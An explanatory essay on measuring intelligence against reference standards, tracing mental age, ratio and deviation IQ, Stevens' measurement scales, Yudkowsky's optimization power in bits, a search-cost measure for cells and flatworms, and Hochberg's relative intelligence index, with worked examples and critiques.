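# Measuring intelligence relative to goal difficulty or an individual's baseline

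## What does it mean to measure intelligence relative to something?

Intelligence is commonly understood as the capacity to reason, learn and solve problems. *Intelligence* (Urbina and Dillon, 2024) notes that it is a hypothetical concept rather than a tangible thing, so it can't be measured directly. Psychologists and AI researchers instead give a solver a task, record the result, and compare it with a reference point, such as the results of other people of the same age, blind guessing, a fixed list of tasks, or the solver's own usual performance. Measuring intelligence relative to a goal's difficulty or an individual's baseline makes that comparison explicit and builds it into the score. Some proposals do this by counting units of information, and others by comparing an achievement with the difficulty of the goal. A small puzzle shows how much the score depends on the comparison.

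Suppose three solvers each place the numbers 1 to 9 in a three-by-three grid so that every row, every column and both diagonals add up to 15, and all three produce the same grid. An eight-year-old who has never seen the puzzle solves it by moving numbered scraps of paper around for forty minutes. A mathematician who learned the pattern as a student writes it down in ten seconds. A simple computer program tries the possible arrangements in numerical order and stops at the first one that works, the 69,075th, in well under a second.

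Who did best depends on the comparison. If only a correct grid counts, all three tie. The program was fastest, but it tried by far the most arrangements, and the mathematician tried the fewest. If most eight-year-olds give up on the puzzle, the child did unusually well for that age, while the mathematician did what any mathematician who knows the pattern would do. But if this child is an enthusiast who normally solves such puzzles in ten minutes, taking forty is poor by the child's own standard, even though it still beats the rest of the class. These verdicts don't contradict one another, and they become a problem only when someone reports one as "the" result without stating the comparison.

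### Bits, complexity and difficulty

Information is measured in *bits*. In a guessing game, one player thinks of a whole number from 1 to 8 and the other asks yes-or-no questions to find it. "Is it above 4?" leaves four candidates whatever the answer, a second well-chosen question leaves two, and a third leaves one. Each answer halves the number of equally likely possibilities and so gives one bit, which means finding the number takes three bits. In general, singling out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, or about 20 bits for one in a million. A badly chosen question usually gives less information. The answer to "Is it above 1?" is yes seven times in eight, and that yes rules out only one candidate, which gives about 0.19 bits.

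The grid puzzle has 362,880 possible arrangements, and eight of them work (one basic pattern, with its rotations and reflections). A random guess has a 1 in 45,360 chance of working, so narrowing the arrangements down to those eight takes log₂ 45,360, or about 15.5, bits of information. This figure is the same for the child, the mathematician and the program because it describes the puzzle. It is a measure of *goal complexity*, which is how much information or computation a goal requires, described without reference to a particular solver.

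*Difficulty* is goal complexity relative to a solver's ability or to another stated reference. The mathematician faced the same 15.5 bits as the child, but she already had them in memory, so the puzzle was hard only for the child. Scoring this difference requires an estimate of what each solver can do. *Expected ability* is how well a given solver would be expected to do on a class of goals, and it is central to the Theory of Intelligences proposed by the biologist Michael Hochberg. It has to cover a class because one solved grid is very little evidence of what the child can do. The *reference standard* is whatever a score is compared with: chance, the solver's own ability, a population or a fixed set of tasks.

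In practice, psychologists seldom calculate the complexity of a test question. *Binet's Error*, a paper on the foundations of intelligence testing, describes the usual procedure, which is to count how often people get the question right. A question that nearly everyone answers is easy and a question that few answer is hard. This works well, but it makes difficulty a fact about the question and the people who sat the test together. Give the same question to six-year-olds and to adults and it will have two difficulties. (Item response models, which estimate people's abilities and questions' difficulties jointly, are an attempt to loosen that tie.)

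### Mental age and the intelligence quotient

These distinctions first had practical consequences in intelligence testing. In the early 1900s the French psychologist Alfred Binet, working with Théodore Simon, wanted a short test to show whether a child's intellectual level was normal or backward. Their first scale was a series of small tasks of increasing difficulty. In some of the easiest tasks, the examiner moved a lighted match to see whether the child's eyes followed it, or offered a piece of chocolate and a cube of wood to see whether the child could tell them apart by sight. Harder tasks tested judgment, which Binet thought mattered far more than memory or sharp senses.

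Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, wrote that his scale strictly gave "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", rather than a measure. His reason was that intellectual qualities cannot be compared as lengths can, by laying one on top of another and seeing how much is left over. He added that for practical needs the classification was equivalent to a measure.

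In 1908 Binet and Simon rearranged the tasks by the age at which most children managed them. They placed repeating five digits and copying a diamond at age seven, counting backwards from 20 at eight, and reciting the months in order at ten. A child's *mental age* is the age whose typical performance the child matches, but it depends on the rule used to turn passes and failures into a single age. Under the strict rule, a child's level was the highest age at which he failed no more than one task. A nine-year-old boy who failed two tasks at nine and two more at ten would drop to the level of eight. Binet and Simon thought it unfair to ignore the tasks he had passed, so they added a year for every five successes above the basic level, which put the same boy, with the same results, back at nine. They admitted that any such rule was arbitrary and warned readers against taking phrases like "the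 intelligence of a child of seven" too literally.

Mental age on its own also leaves out something teachers wanted to know. A child of three who is one year behind is in a very different position from a child of ten who is one year behind. The German psychologist William Stern therefore proposed dividing where others had subtracted: as the biographical entry *Stern, Louis William* describes it, he replaced the gap between mental age and chronological age with their ratio. Stern wrote the normal value as 1. American psychologists multiplied by 100, and that is the form that stuck:

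IQ = (mental age ÷ chronological age) × 100

A child of 8 with a mental age of 10 scores 10 ÷ 8 × 100 = 125. A child of 4 with a mental age of 6 is also two years ahead but scores 150. A child who always performs at two-thirds of the normal level is one year behind at age three, two years behind at six and four years behind at twelve, but has a quotient of 67 at all three ages.

The critic W. Peters objected that this stability results from how psychologists build the test and is not a discovery about children. In *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, Stern partly conceded the point. Test makers move tasks from one age to another until the average child of each age has a mental age equal to his real age. They therefore build in the average of 100 at every age, and finding it again shows only that they did this properly. Only repeated testing of the same children can show whether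 a particular child keeps the same quotient as he grows. The American retests that Stern cited suggested a fair amount of stability. About half of the second scores fell within 5 points of the first, and a change of 15 points had about a 1 in 20 chance. Stern still did not consider the quotient a formula for a person's whole mind, and he thought it was better at ruling out unsuitable schools and professions than at predicting success.

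The quotient does not work for adults because chronological age keeps rising steadily while test performance does not. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains that the averages of successive age groups draw together from adolescence onwards. Someone who performs at the average level for a sixteen-year-old scores 100 at sixteen, but the same performance would score 50 at thirty-two and 25 at sixty-four, even though the person had not become less intelligent.

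In the Stanford-Binet scale, the American revision that Lewis Terman published in 1916, examiners counted anyone over sixteen as exactly sixteen. An eighteen-year-old and a sixty-year-old who both had a mental age of twelve would therefore each score 75. This rule stopped scores from falling as adults aged, but it didn't give mental ages above sixteen a clear meaning. If twenty-year-olds on average do no better than sixteen-year-olds, "a mental age of twenty" doesn't describe a distinct level of performance. Terman still extended the scale upwards by crediting a fixed number of months for each adult task. Anyone who passed every task reached a mental age of nineteen and a half, so the highest possible adult score was 19.5 ÷ 16 × 100, or about 122. The way Terman assigned months set this limit, regardless of how able adults can be.

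Wechsler's *The Measurement of Adult Intelligence* (1939) presented a scale built specifically for adults, at a time when most of the tests in use with them had no norms for anyone over 18. David Wechsler, an American psychologist, abandoned the quotient and kept the name. As New World Encyclopedia's *David Wechsler* recounts, he gave the average person a score of 100 by decree and added or took away 15 points for each standard deviation above or below it. (The standard deviation is the usual statistical measure of how widely a set of scores spreads around its average.) In the modern form the comparison group is people of the same age:

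IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) ÷ s

Here x is the person's test score, m is the average for their age group and s is the group's standard deviation. Someone who scores 62 in an age group with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 12 is one standard deviation above average and gets 115. The same 62 in an age group with an average of 56 and the same standard deviation gives 107.5. Because the formula doesn't divide by age, the result doesn't automatically fall as a person gets older.

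This *deviation IQ* also fixes a less obvious fault in the quotient. Our eight-year-old with a mental age of 10 scores 125 on Stern's ratio regardless of how unusual it is for an eight-year-old to be two years ahead. If the standard deviation of mental ages at eight is one year, the child is two standard deviations above average and would have a deviation IQ of 130. If the standard deviation is 1.6 years, the score would be about 119. Using 15 points per standard deviation is a convention. *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children* mentions tests that use 16 or 24 points instead, on which a person two standard deviations above average scores 132 or 148, compared with 130 on Wechsler's scale. An IQ score should therefore be reported with the name of the test.

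### Position in a group, or mastery of a task

Deviation IQ is a *norm-referenced* score, which means it gives a person's position in a group. A *criterion-referenced* score records what the person has mastered, regardless of how others perform. For example, a driving examiner who passes every candidate able to park, signal and stop safely is using a criterion. If the examiner instead passed the best tenth of each day's candidates, that would be a norm, and dangerous drivers would pass on any day when fewer than a tenth of the candidates could drive safely.

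A deviation IQ shows how someone compares with others of the same age, but not how much they can do. An eight-year-old and a forty-year-old who both score 115 have the same standing among their contemporaries, but the adult can do many things the child cannot. Similarly, if every child in a country improved by the same amount and the test's publisher then recalculated the averages, no child's score would change. "Solved the grid" has the opposite weakness, since it applies equally to the child, the mathematician and the program and doesn't show which result should surprise us.

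Real tests combine mastery of a task with comparison to other people. Whether a three-year-old can name three out of five familiar objects is a matter of mastery. But the task's placement at age three depends on how other children perform and on how many correct answers the examiner requires. Terman thought that if examiners required three out of three, the same task would probably belong at age four.

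### What the numbers allow

People average scores, subtract them, and claim that one score is twice another. The psychologist S. S. Stevens worked out a way to tell which of these operations make sense. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and then asked how much the numerals could change before the scale no longer served its purpose. The numbers on football shirts can be anything as long as no two players share one, and he called this a nominal scale. The other three scales in his scheme are the ones that matter for test scores.

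On an *ordinal* scale, such as the hardness of minerals, we can compare more and less, and we can change the numbers in any way that keeps their order. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, we can also compare differences, but the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 (in Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50). A *ratio* scale, such as length, has a true zero, so we can also compare ratios. A plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

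Stevens placed intelligence tests among the ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales", and saw no need to define zero intelligence. An IQ of 140 is higher than an IQ of 70 but does not represent twice as much intelligence. Stern's quotient can easily be misread this way because it is a ratio of two ages, and ages in years form a ratio scale. But Stern pointed out that the steps between age levels are equal only in calendar time. He wrote that it is meaningless to say that the difference in children's achievements between ages six and seven is larger than, smaller than or equal to the difference between ages ten and eleven.

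Even averages are risky on an ordinal scale. Suppose one pair of pupils scores 1 and 9 on a test and another pair scores 4 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. If we replace every score by its square root, all four pupils stay in the same order, but the averages become 2 and about 2.1, and the second pair is ahead. If the test establishes only order, both sets of numbers are equally valid, and the question of which pair did better on average has no answer. This matters for deviation IQ, whose formula uses an average and a standard deviation. Stevens thought that, strictly speaking, neither should be used with ordinal data, but he did not want to outlaw them because they often led to fruitful results. He thought the error depended on how unequal the scale's steps are. He seems never to have settled the matter. In a 1959 table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*,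 he listed standard scores under interval scales with a question mark.

Statisticians have disputed this scheme ever since. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complained that its modern users, including designers of statistical software, ignored both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. They may well be right that the scale type assigned to data should not dictate which statistics a researcher may compute. But we still couldn't say that someone with an IQ of 140 is twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, because nobody has a procedure for showing that two people's intelligence stands in that ratio.

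Time has a true zero, so if the program solves the grid puzzle in a tenth of a second and the mathematician takes ten seconds, the program is a hundred times as fast. Bits also have a true zero, and a puzzle worth 30 bits requires twice as many halvings as one worth 15. But concluding that one solver is "a hundred times as intelligent" as another, or even "twice as intelligent", would also require intelligence to rise in proportion to speed or bits, which these measurements alone don't establish.

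## How would intelligence be measured in bits, and why look for another unit?

An IQ score needs an age group for comparison, and nobody could assemble one for a chess program, an ant colony or natural selection. Bits seem to avoid this problem, since the grid puzzle is worth about 15.5 bits even if nobody ever tries it. If we could count the bits a solver gains over chance, we would have one unit for every kind of solver and task, with a true zero and no dependence on a human average.

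"Information" was a vague word until Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication made it a quantity that engineers could measure on one scale in very different settings. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, explores whether *optimisation*, the steering of events towards a preferred outcome, could get a unit in the same way. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already made the best-known proposal, and he wanted a definition that wasn't specific to humans. He compared using IQ for this purpose to the Wright brothers designing their aeroplane around a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon.

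### Optimization power

Suppose a panel has ten on-off switches, and only one of its 1,024 possible settings opens a door. An agent wants the door open and, failing that, wants as many switches as possible in the right position. The method in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) has three steps. Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. Work out what fraction of them are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Then take the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction:

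optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

An agent that opens the door has achieved one of 1,024 equally likely outcomes and scores 10 bits. With nine switches right, 11 settings are at least as good (the perfect one and the ten near misses), and the score drops to 6.5 bits. With five right, 638 settings are at least as good, and the score is 0.7 bits. If every switch is wrong, all 1,024 settings are at least as good, and the score is zero.

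The same calculation applies in principle to anything with a goal. In an earlier post, *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky applied the idea to a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a vehicle. Better cars than the Corolla are possible, but its designers still had to find an arrangement within a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to calculate the exact figure for a car, and thought of optimization power as an ideal that practical measures could approximate.

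The method needs only an ordinal ranking of outcomes. Scores from independent tasks add up, so hitting a one-in-four target (2 bits) and a one-in-eight target (3 bits) is equivalent to hitting a one-in-32 target (5 bits). For an action with uncertain results, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the average score, so a plan that opens the door half the time and otherwise gets every switch wrong scores 5 bits.

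Yudkowsky also treated the number as evidence of optimisation, because it measures how surprised we should be by an outcome this good if nothing were steering events. One commenter pointed out that if we know in advance that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* an optimiser, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 times.

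All this assumes that we know what the agent wants. Someone could flip a coin 30 times, announce that the resulting string was exactly what they wanted, and claim 30 bits whatever the result. Yudkowsky's remedy was to treat a goal as a hypothesis, which we should accept only if it shortens our total description of what happens, including the description of the system's preferences and power. Describing a desire for precisely that string requires spelling out the string, so attributing the desire to the coin flipper doesn't shorten the total.

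### Rare targets and hard problems

A reader of Yudkowsky's posts challenged the measure with two tasks. In both, the solver must output 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only two answers are correct, all zeros and all ones. Hitting one of these two outcomes out of 2^10,000,000 counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. In the second task, the output must be a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Vastly more files meet that condition, so the song scores fewer bits. But the second task takes much more work than the first, which anyone who has written a few lines of code can do.

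Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks trivial because we immediately see a short program that solves it, and we don't notice the work our minds did in finding that program. A solver that could only submit random strings to a tester and hear "pass" or "fail" really would find the identical bits harder. That is true, but another reader pointed out that such a solver faces a different problem. If the tester gave marks for getting closer, the identical bits would be easy again and the song would still be hard. So the objection stands, at least against using bits as a measure of difficulty. The count gives the size of the target, and how hard the target is to hit also depends on what guides the solver towards it. (The length of the shortest program that produces an output, its *algorithmic complexity*, would rank the two tasks the other way round.)

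In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a commenter made the same point with two problems: finding the number y for which x + y = z, and finding a combination of true and false values that makes a long logical formula true. If a random guess has a one in 2⁶⁴ chance of solving either problem, a correct answer to either is worth 64 bits. The first takes one subtraction, which a pocket calculator can do. Nobody knows a method that solves the second quickly for every formula, and a machine that had one would be far more useful than the calculator.

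Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he observed that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail could never find them. They judge how improbable a solution is relative to a mind that already finds the obvious ones without effort. They also count effort differently. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer, saw winning at chess as a single large effort, but the machine had to search again in every game. He concluded that human "impressiveness" is a complicated quantity, and that we should derive it from optimization power instead of using it as the starting point. This is a reasonable defence of the unit, but it doesn't explain difficulty, and any explanation will have to refer to the solver.

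### Rare and valuable

Bits also leave out how good an outcome is. The panel's door might open onto a fortune or onto nothing of value, and the agent scores 10 bits either way. *How to measure optimisation power* raised this as a worry about AI. A system might find a solution ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and we would have no reason to fear that system.

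Some commenters thought this was a feature. If an enormous search yields only a tiny improvement, the limit lies in the world rather than in the solver. Suppose half of all solutions to a problem achieve at least 99% of the maximum value. One bit is enough to reach that half, and another hundred bits can add at most another 1% of the maximum. This seems right, but anyone who wants to know what a solver will accomplish then needs a second number for the value of the outcome.

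The omission can even make the worse of two plans score higher. Suppose three prizes worth £0, £3 and £4 are equally likely by default, and an agent wants to win as much money as possible on average. A plan that always wins £3 reaches the top two-thirds of outcomes and scores 0.58 bits. A plan that wins £4 half the time and nothing otherwise scores 0.79 bits, which is half the 1.58 bits that the £4 prize is worth. The second plan scores higher, although it wins only £2 on average.

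One remedy in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count of outcomes with their *utility*, a number for how much the agent values each one. It measures the expected utility under the default relative to the worst outcome, then finds the share that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is the negative logarithm of that share. This doesn't help with the three prizes, because all of the value above zero comes from the £3 and £4 prizes, so winning £3 scores zero, the same as winning £0. The post rejected the formula because it is sensitive to the worst outcome listed. Adding a million-pound loss that has no chance of happening raises the score for winning £4 from 0.81 to 1.58 bits.

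Another approach in the post comes from the AI researcher John Wentworth. He turned utilities into probabilities, so that each extra unit of utility makes an outcome twice as probable in an imaginary distribution. An efficient code gives more probable outcomes shorter descriptions, so each extra unit of utility also saves one bit, and maximising utility is the same as minimising description length. The mathematics works, but the number of bits depends on the unit of utility. Moving from £3 to £4 saves 1 bit if we count the prizes in pounds and 100 bits if we count them in pence, even though the agent's preferences are the same.

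These repairs keep failing for a mathematical reason. We might want a measure that varies smoothly, doesn't depend on the choice of units, rises whenever expected utility rises, stays at zero when expected utility doesn't change, and works by averaging scores for single outcomes. The only measure with all of these properties is expected utility itself, with some particular choice of zero and unit. Any other measure must lack at least one of them. Yudkowsky's lacks the link with expected utility, which is why it could favour the worse gamble.

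### The cost of the search

Optimization power also ignores how the agent found the answer. On the panel, an agent that works out the code from a clue scores 10 bits, and so does one that tries every setting until the door opens. With unlimited time, exhaustive search is the best possible "optimiser" for almost any problem whose answers can be checked. Defenders replied that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and its deadline. If an AI has one year to produce something and its exhaustive search needs a thousand, it will probably produce nothing and score close to zero. This answers the objection for a particular machine with a fixed deadline, but the same search method will still get different scores if it is given ten minutes or ten years.

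Yudkowsky himself defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and never equated it with raw bits. A commenter had objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. For example, a fool who learns the password to a huge forgotten bank account can suddenly bring about things that Einstein couldn't. "Cross-domain" means that the agent has to succeed in many different settings, so one panel isn't enough. The formal measure of the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter also requires this. To measure efficiency, *Optimization* proposes dividing the bits by the resources used. Natural selection produced butterflies, which human engineers can't yet build, but it is stupid by this standard because it needed billions of years and a whole planet of organisms.

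Dividing bits by the resources used makes long searches look inefficient, because bits grow with the logarithm of the number of tries. A blind searcher that tries about a thousand settings can expect to find something worth about 10 bits, or roughly 0.01 bits per try. If it continues to a million tries, it can expect about 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per try, so it looks some 500 times less efficient although its method hasn't changed. There is also no obvious way to combine time, energy, memory and computation into a single total. Yudkowsky later admitted that the division was hand-waving, meant to remind people to pay attention to resources.

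A more careful version comes from biology. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, wanted a measure of intelligence that would work for single cells as well as for animals with brains. They compare what it costs an organism to reach a goal with what it would cost a blind random search to reach the same goal:

K = log₁₀ (expected cost of blind search ÷ expected cost of the agent's search)

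K is zero for an agent that does no better than chance, and each unit of K, about 3.32 bits, means a tenfold reduction in the resources used compared with a random search. Those resources can be measured in seconds, energy or any other unit, but the unit, the available moves and the constraints must be the same for both searches.

On the switch panel, this treats exhaustive search much more sensibly. A blind searcher that sets all ten switches at random on each try needs 1,024 tries on average. A machine that tries the settings in order without repeating any needs about 512, so it saves only 1 bit. An agent that follows clues and needs 64 tries saves 4 bits, and only an agent that gets the code right on the first try saves the full 10.

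Chis-Ciure and Levin's simplest biological case is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which finds food by following a chemical signal. The cell has to travel about 100 micrometres, or ten times its own length. To estimate how long this would take by random wandering, they square the distance and divide by the rate at which such cells spread out when they move without direction, 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. The result is 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. Amoebas following the signal take about 100 seconds, which is 150 to 200 times as fast, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30, or 7.2 to 7.6 bits.

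Even here, the score depends on how we model blind search. A common alternative formula for random wandering has an extra factor of two, which halves the blind time and takes one bit off the amoeba's score. Chis-Ciure and Levin report this and warn that K "is only as good as the null model", meaning the model of blind search. They regard the effect as small, which is true for the amoeba.

K is much larger in their other example, a flatworm that regrows its head in water containing barium, which destroyed its first head. The worm alters the activity of about 2,700 genes and takes 37 days. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that survival requires the right combination of ten of those genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ such combinations. If 100,000 cells searched blindly, each testing one combination every 30 hours, the search would take about 10²⁰ years. That makes K about 21, or 70 bits. They call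 this estimate conservative because the real search space is probably larger. But if the worm needed five genes instead of ten, the same calculation would give a K of about 8.6, or 29 bits, and K would fall further if many different combinations worked. The 70 bits therefore depend mostly on an assumption about the problem and very little on the 37 days the worm takes.

### What would have happened anyway

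Yudkowsky's count has a null model too. When we gave the agent 10 bits for opening the door, we assumed that all 1,024 settings were equally likely without it. Suppose instead that a caretaker checks the panel every morning and leaves the door open one day in four. The right setting then has a probability of 1/4 before the agent does anything, so the agent scores −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits, rather than 10, for flipping the same switches and opening the same door.

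The assumed probabilities are the *default distribution*, which describes how likely each outcome would be if the agent didn't act. *Measuring Optimization Power* already included them, as a "prior measure" of unoptimised probabilities, and counting equally likely outcomes is only the simplest case. The general formula is:

optimization power = −log₂ (default probability of doing at least this well)

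The discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room would otherwise have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy, the robot gets 11 bits. If a flatmate would have tidied it half the time anyway, the robot gets 1 bit for the same work.

Changing the list of possible outcomes can have the same effect. Suppose a program must print a whole number, the smaller the better, and it prints 0. If the printer allows ten digits and we treat every number as equally likely, the program scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores about 66 because it could have printed many more bad numbers, even though the task is no harder.

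One critic in that discussion argued that finding the right default is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in the desert, so we would like getting one in the desert to count for more bits, which means giving it a lower default probability. But to know how much lower, we must already know what makes some goals harder than others, which is what we wanted to learn from the measure.

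A defender of the measure suggested settling the matter by experiment, by messing up the room twice in the same way and recording what happens with the robot and without it. Repeated trials would give a decent estimate of the default probability for a room. This is much harder for events that happen only once, or when removing the agent changes everything else as well. For example, we can't rerun the twentieth century without Toyota to see which cars people would have driven.

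Even in a perfect experiment, someone has to decide what would take the agent's place for comparison. It could be an empty room, a machine pressing switches at random, or an average adult. Each is a legitimate choice, and each gives a different number of bits. If an average adult would open the door half the time, an agent that opens it scores 1 bit, but that score depends on the human norm that bits were supposed to replace. Raw bits therefore rely on a reference standard just as IQ does, though the standard is easier to overlook because the unit is the same whichever comparison is used. Hochberg's Theory of Intelligences, which has its own information index, makes the reference explicit by including the solver's expected ability in the score.

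## How does the Theory of Intelligences scale achievement by difficulty?

In *Towards a Theory of Intelligences*, Hochberg (2025) wanted a single framework for every kind of system, from crystals and bacteria to people and AI. He objected that most existing theories take humans as their reference. He started by defining intelligence broadly as the ability to resolve uncertainty and so produce a result or reach a goal.

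Optimization power depends only on the outcome, whereas for Hochberg the information that matters is in the path to the goal. A solver that guesses correctly may get a reward, but it has learned nothing it can rely on next time.

### Solving and planning

Suppose a historian wants to reconstruct a lost railway timetable from boxes of old papers. In Hochberg's terms, each box is a subgoal, and the boxes she opens make up her path. *Solving* means reducing the uncertainty at one subgoal, which here means learning what she can from one box. *Planning* means choosing which subgoals to tackle and in what order. Hochberg's own example is chess, where solving is dealing with a single move and planning is choosing that move with later ones in mind.

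The first box contains 200 bits of information that the historian doesn't yet have. Most of it concerns wages and coal deliveries, and only 50 bits help with the timetable. She extracts 40 of those, so her solving score for this box is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. The second box contains 10 useful bits and she finds 5, which gives 0.5. Her average solving score is 0.65. Anything in the second box that repeats the first adds nothing. The theory also allows for subgoals at which a solver loses information, as she might from a misleading document.

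The planning score compares the boxes the historian chose with the ones she should have chosen. Suppose the best plan was to open the first box and two others with 30 and 20 useful bits, for a total of 100. Her two boxes contained a total of 60 useful bits, so her planning score is 0.6, regardless of how much she got out of them. Hochberg also gives a formula with two levels of planning, for solvers who choose a broad strategy before the individual steps. A chess player does this for the opening, the middle game and the endgame, and the historian might choose an archive before a box.

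Together, solving and planning give the information index, which he writes as I:

I = useful information gained ÷ total useful information available under the best plan

The historian gained 45 of a possible 100 bits, so her I is 0.45. The formula has no separate term for planning, but planning still affects I because she can't learn anything from a box she never opens. An assistant who opened only the second box and got everything useful out of it would have a perfect solving score but an I of only 0.1. Another assistant who opened the three best boxes but understood a tenth of what was useful in them would have a perfect planning score and also an I of 0.1.

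Read literally, Hochberg's intermediate formula multiplies the overall planning score by the sum of the solving scores, which gives the historian 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.78 instead of the correct 0.45. The correct calculation weights each box's solving score by that box's share of the 100 bits, so the first box contributes 0.5 × 0.8 and the second 0.1 × 0.5. Hochberg seems to intend this, since he says that planning supplies a weight at each subgoal, and the final formula is sound on that reading.

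Multiplying solving by planning is also a choice, and Hochberg admits that any such weighting is arbitrary. For example, one student may use an efficient method but get the wrong answer, while another uses a poor method and picks the right answer on a multiple-choice test, perhaps by luck. A machine marking the test would give the second student full points, but an examiner who cares about the reasoning would be more impressed by the first. The April 2024 version let the weights on solving and planning be adjusted. An assistant that scored 1 for solving and 0.1 for planning would have received 0.55 with equal weights and 0.1 with all the weight on planning. The 2025 version drops the adjustable weights.

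A high I doesn't guarantee success. Someone who knows all but the last digit of a safe's combination has most of the information, but the safe is still locked. Hochberg makes the same point about chess, where a brilliant sequence of moves may not win. He suggests that some goals have only a threshold, such as victory, while others also have a margin beyond it, such as the size of a profit, but his index doesn't distinguish between them. The index also doesn't include speed, although he says we could divide the information gained at each subgoal by the time or energy spent there.

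### Difficulty and the relative index

The measure I does not account for who is doing the work. If an experienced railway historian and a first-year student both recover 45 of the 100 bits, both score 0.45. People may use "intelligence" to mean reaching goals of any kind, overcoming difficult ones, or impressing observers. I measures the first. Hochberg wanted a companion measure for the second because the same goal can be effortless for one system and demanding for another, and because observers disagree about what looks hard.

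He therefore writes difficulty as a ratio, drawing on an earlier discussion by the AI researcher François Chollet:

D = C ÷ Q

C is the complexity of the goal, the least potential information that a solver needs to achieve it. By his main definition, this is the total useful information available under the best plan, which is 100 bits for the timetable. Q is the solver's expected ability on goals of that class. A goal is hard for the solver if C is larger than Q and easy if C is smaller.

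Under this definition, a goal can be difficult because it is complex or unfamiliar. Q is lower for goals further from the solver's expertise, so a railway historian would have a lower Q for medieval tax rolls than for railways. Hochberg's example of a familiar but difficult goal is a very large Sudoku, which takes considerable work even for someone who knows exactly how to solve it.

Multiplying the information index by difficulty gives the *relative index*:

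relative index = D × I = C × I ÷ Q

In an invented example, a novice and an expert both try to reconstruct the timetable, and C is 100 bits for both. The novice has an expected ability of 20 bits and gains 50 bits. The expert has an expected ability of 80 bits and gains 90 bits.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Useful information gained | 50 bits | 90 bits |
| Information index (I) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
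| Own expected ability (Q) | 20 bits | 80 bits |
| Difficulty (C ÷ Q) | 5 | 1.25 |
| Relative index, using own ability | 2.5 | 1.125 |
| Relative index, using a shared ability of 50 bits | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The expert recovered much more of the timetable and has the higher I, but the novice's relative index is more than twice the expert's. The goal was four times as difficult for the novice, which more than makes up for the smaller gain. The novice therefore exceeded expectations by more, but the expert would be the better person to hire to reconstruct another timetable.

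The last row of the table replaces each solver's own Q with *benchmarked ability*, the average expected ability of a reference population. With Q set to 50 bits for both solvers, the goal has a difficulty of 2 for each, and the expert is ahead again. Hochberg allows this substitution and says that Q could also be an estimate of random noise. If opening boxes at random would yield 5 bits on average, the novice would score 10 and the expert 18. Any shared Q divides both gains by the same number, so the solvers stay in the order of their raw gains, and the expert's score is always 1.8 times the novice's.

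Besides ranking two people, Hochberg proposes comparing achievement with expected ability over many similar tasks. The average would show the effect of training or experience, and the spread would show the effect of a noisy environment. The same comparison could track one system as it develops, or two successive versions of a language model. He also argues that difficulty matters in biology because the traits of living things never match all the challenges they meet and evolution always lags behind changes in the environment, so organisms constantly face goals that are hard for them in particular.

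### Complexity cancels out

The relative index seems to give credit for taking on complex goals, since C appears in its numerator. But C is also in the denominator of I:

C × (information gained ÷ C) ÷ Q = information gained ÷ Q

This cancellation follows from Hochberg's formulas as long as C is the total under the best plan, though he doesn't carry it out himself. The novice's score is 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5 and the expert's is 90 ÷ 80 = 1.125, and neither calculation uses the timetable's total of 100 bits. Suppose the novice had instead gained 50 bits towards a goal of 1,000 bits, with the same expected ability. I would be 0.05 and D would be 50, so the relative index would still be 2.5, even though the novice would have got only a twentieth of the way to the goal instead of half.

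The Theory of Intelligences notes that complexity cancels out of its formula for the evolution of intelligence. The formula compares a mutant's relative index with the population average on the same task, so complexity appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Under the theory's main definition, however, complexity has already cancelled out of each score separately.

Complexity still limits the maximum score. Nobody can gain more than C bits, so I is at most 1 and the relative index is at most D. An expert who reconstructed the timetable perfectly would score 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25. The novice would score higher than that by recovering more than 25 bits, a quarter of the timetable.

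Because of this limit, the relative index can give a perfect result on an easy goal the same score as a very poor result on a hard one. The expert scores 10 ÷ 80 = 0.125 both for completing a 10-bit goal perfectly and for recovering only 10 of the timetable's 100 bits. Hochberg interprets an expected ability far above both C and I as a sign of "lower than expected performance on an easy goal", but a perfect result on an easy goal fits the same pattern. One remedy would be to divide the gain by the smaller of Q and C, so that a perfect result on the 10-bit goal would score 1.

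If we tried to avoid the problem by defining Q as the information this solver will probably gain on this particular goal, the theory would have no easy goals. Q could never be larger than C, because a solver can't gain more information than there is to gain, so difficulty could never be below 1.

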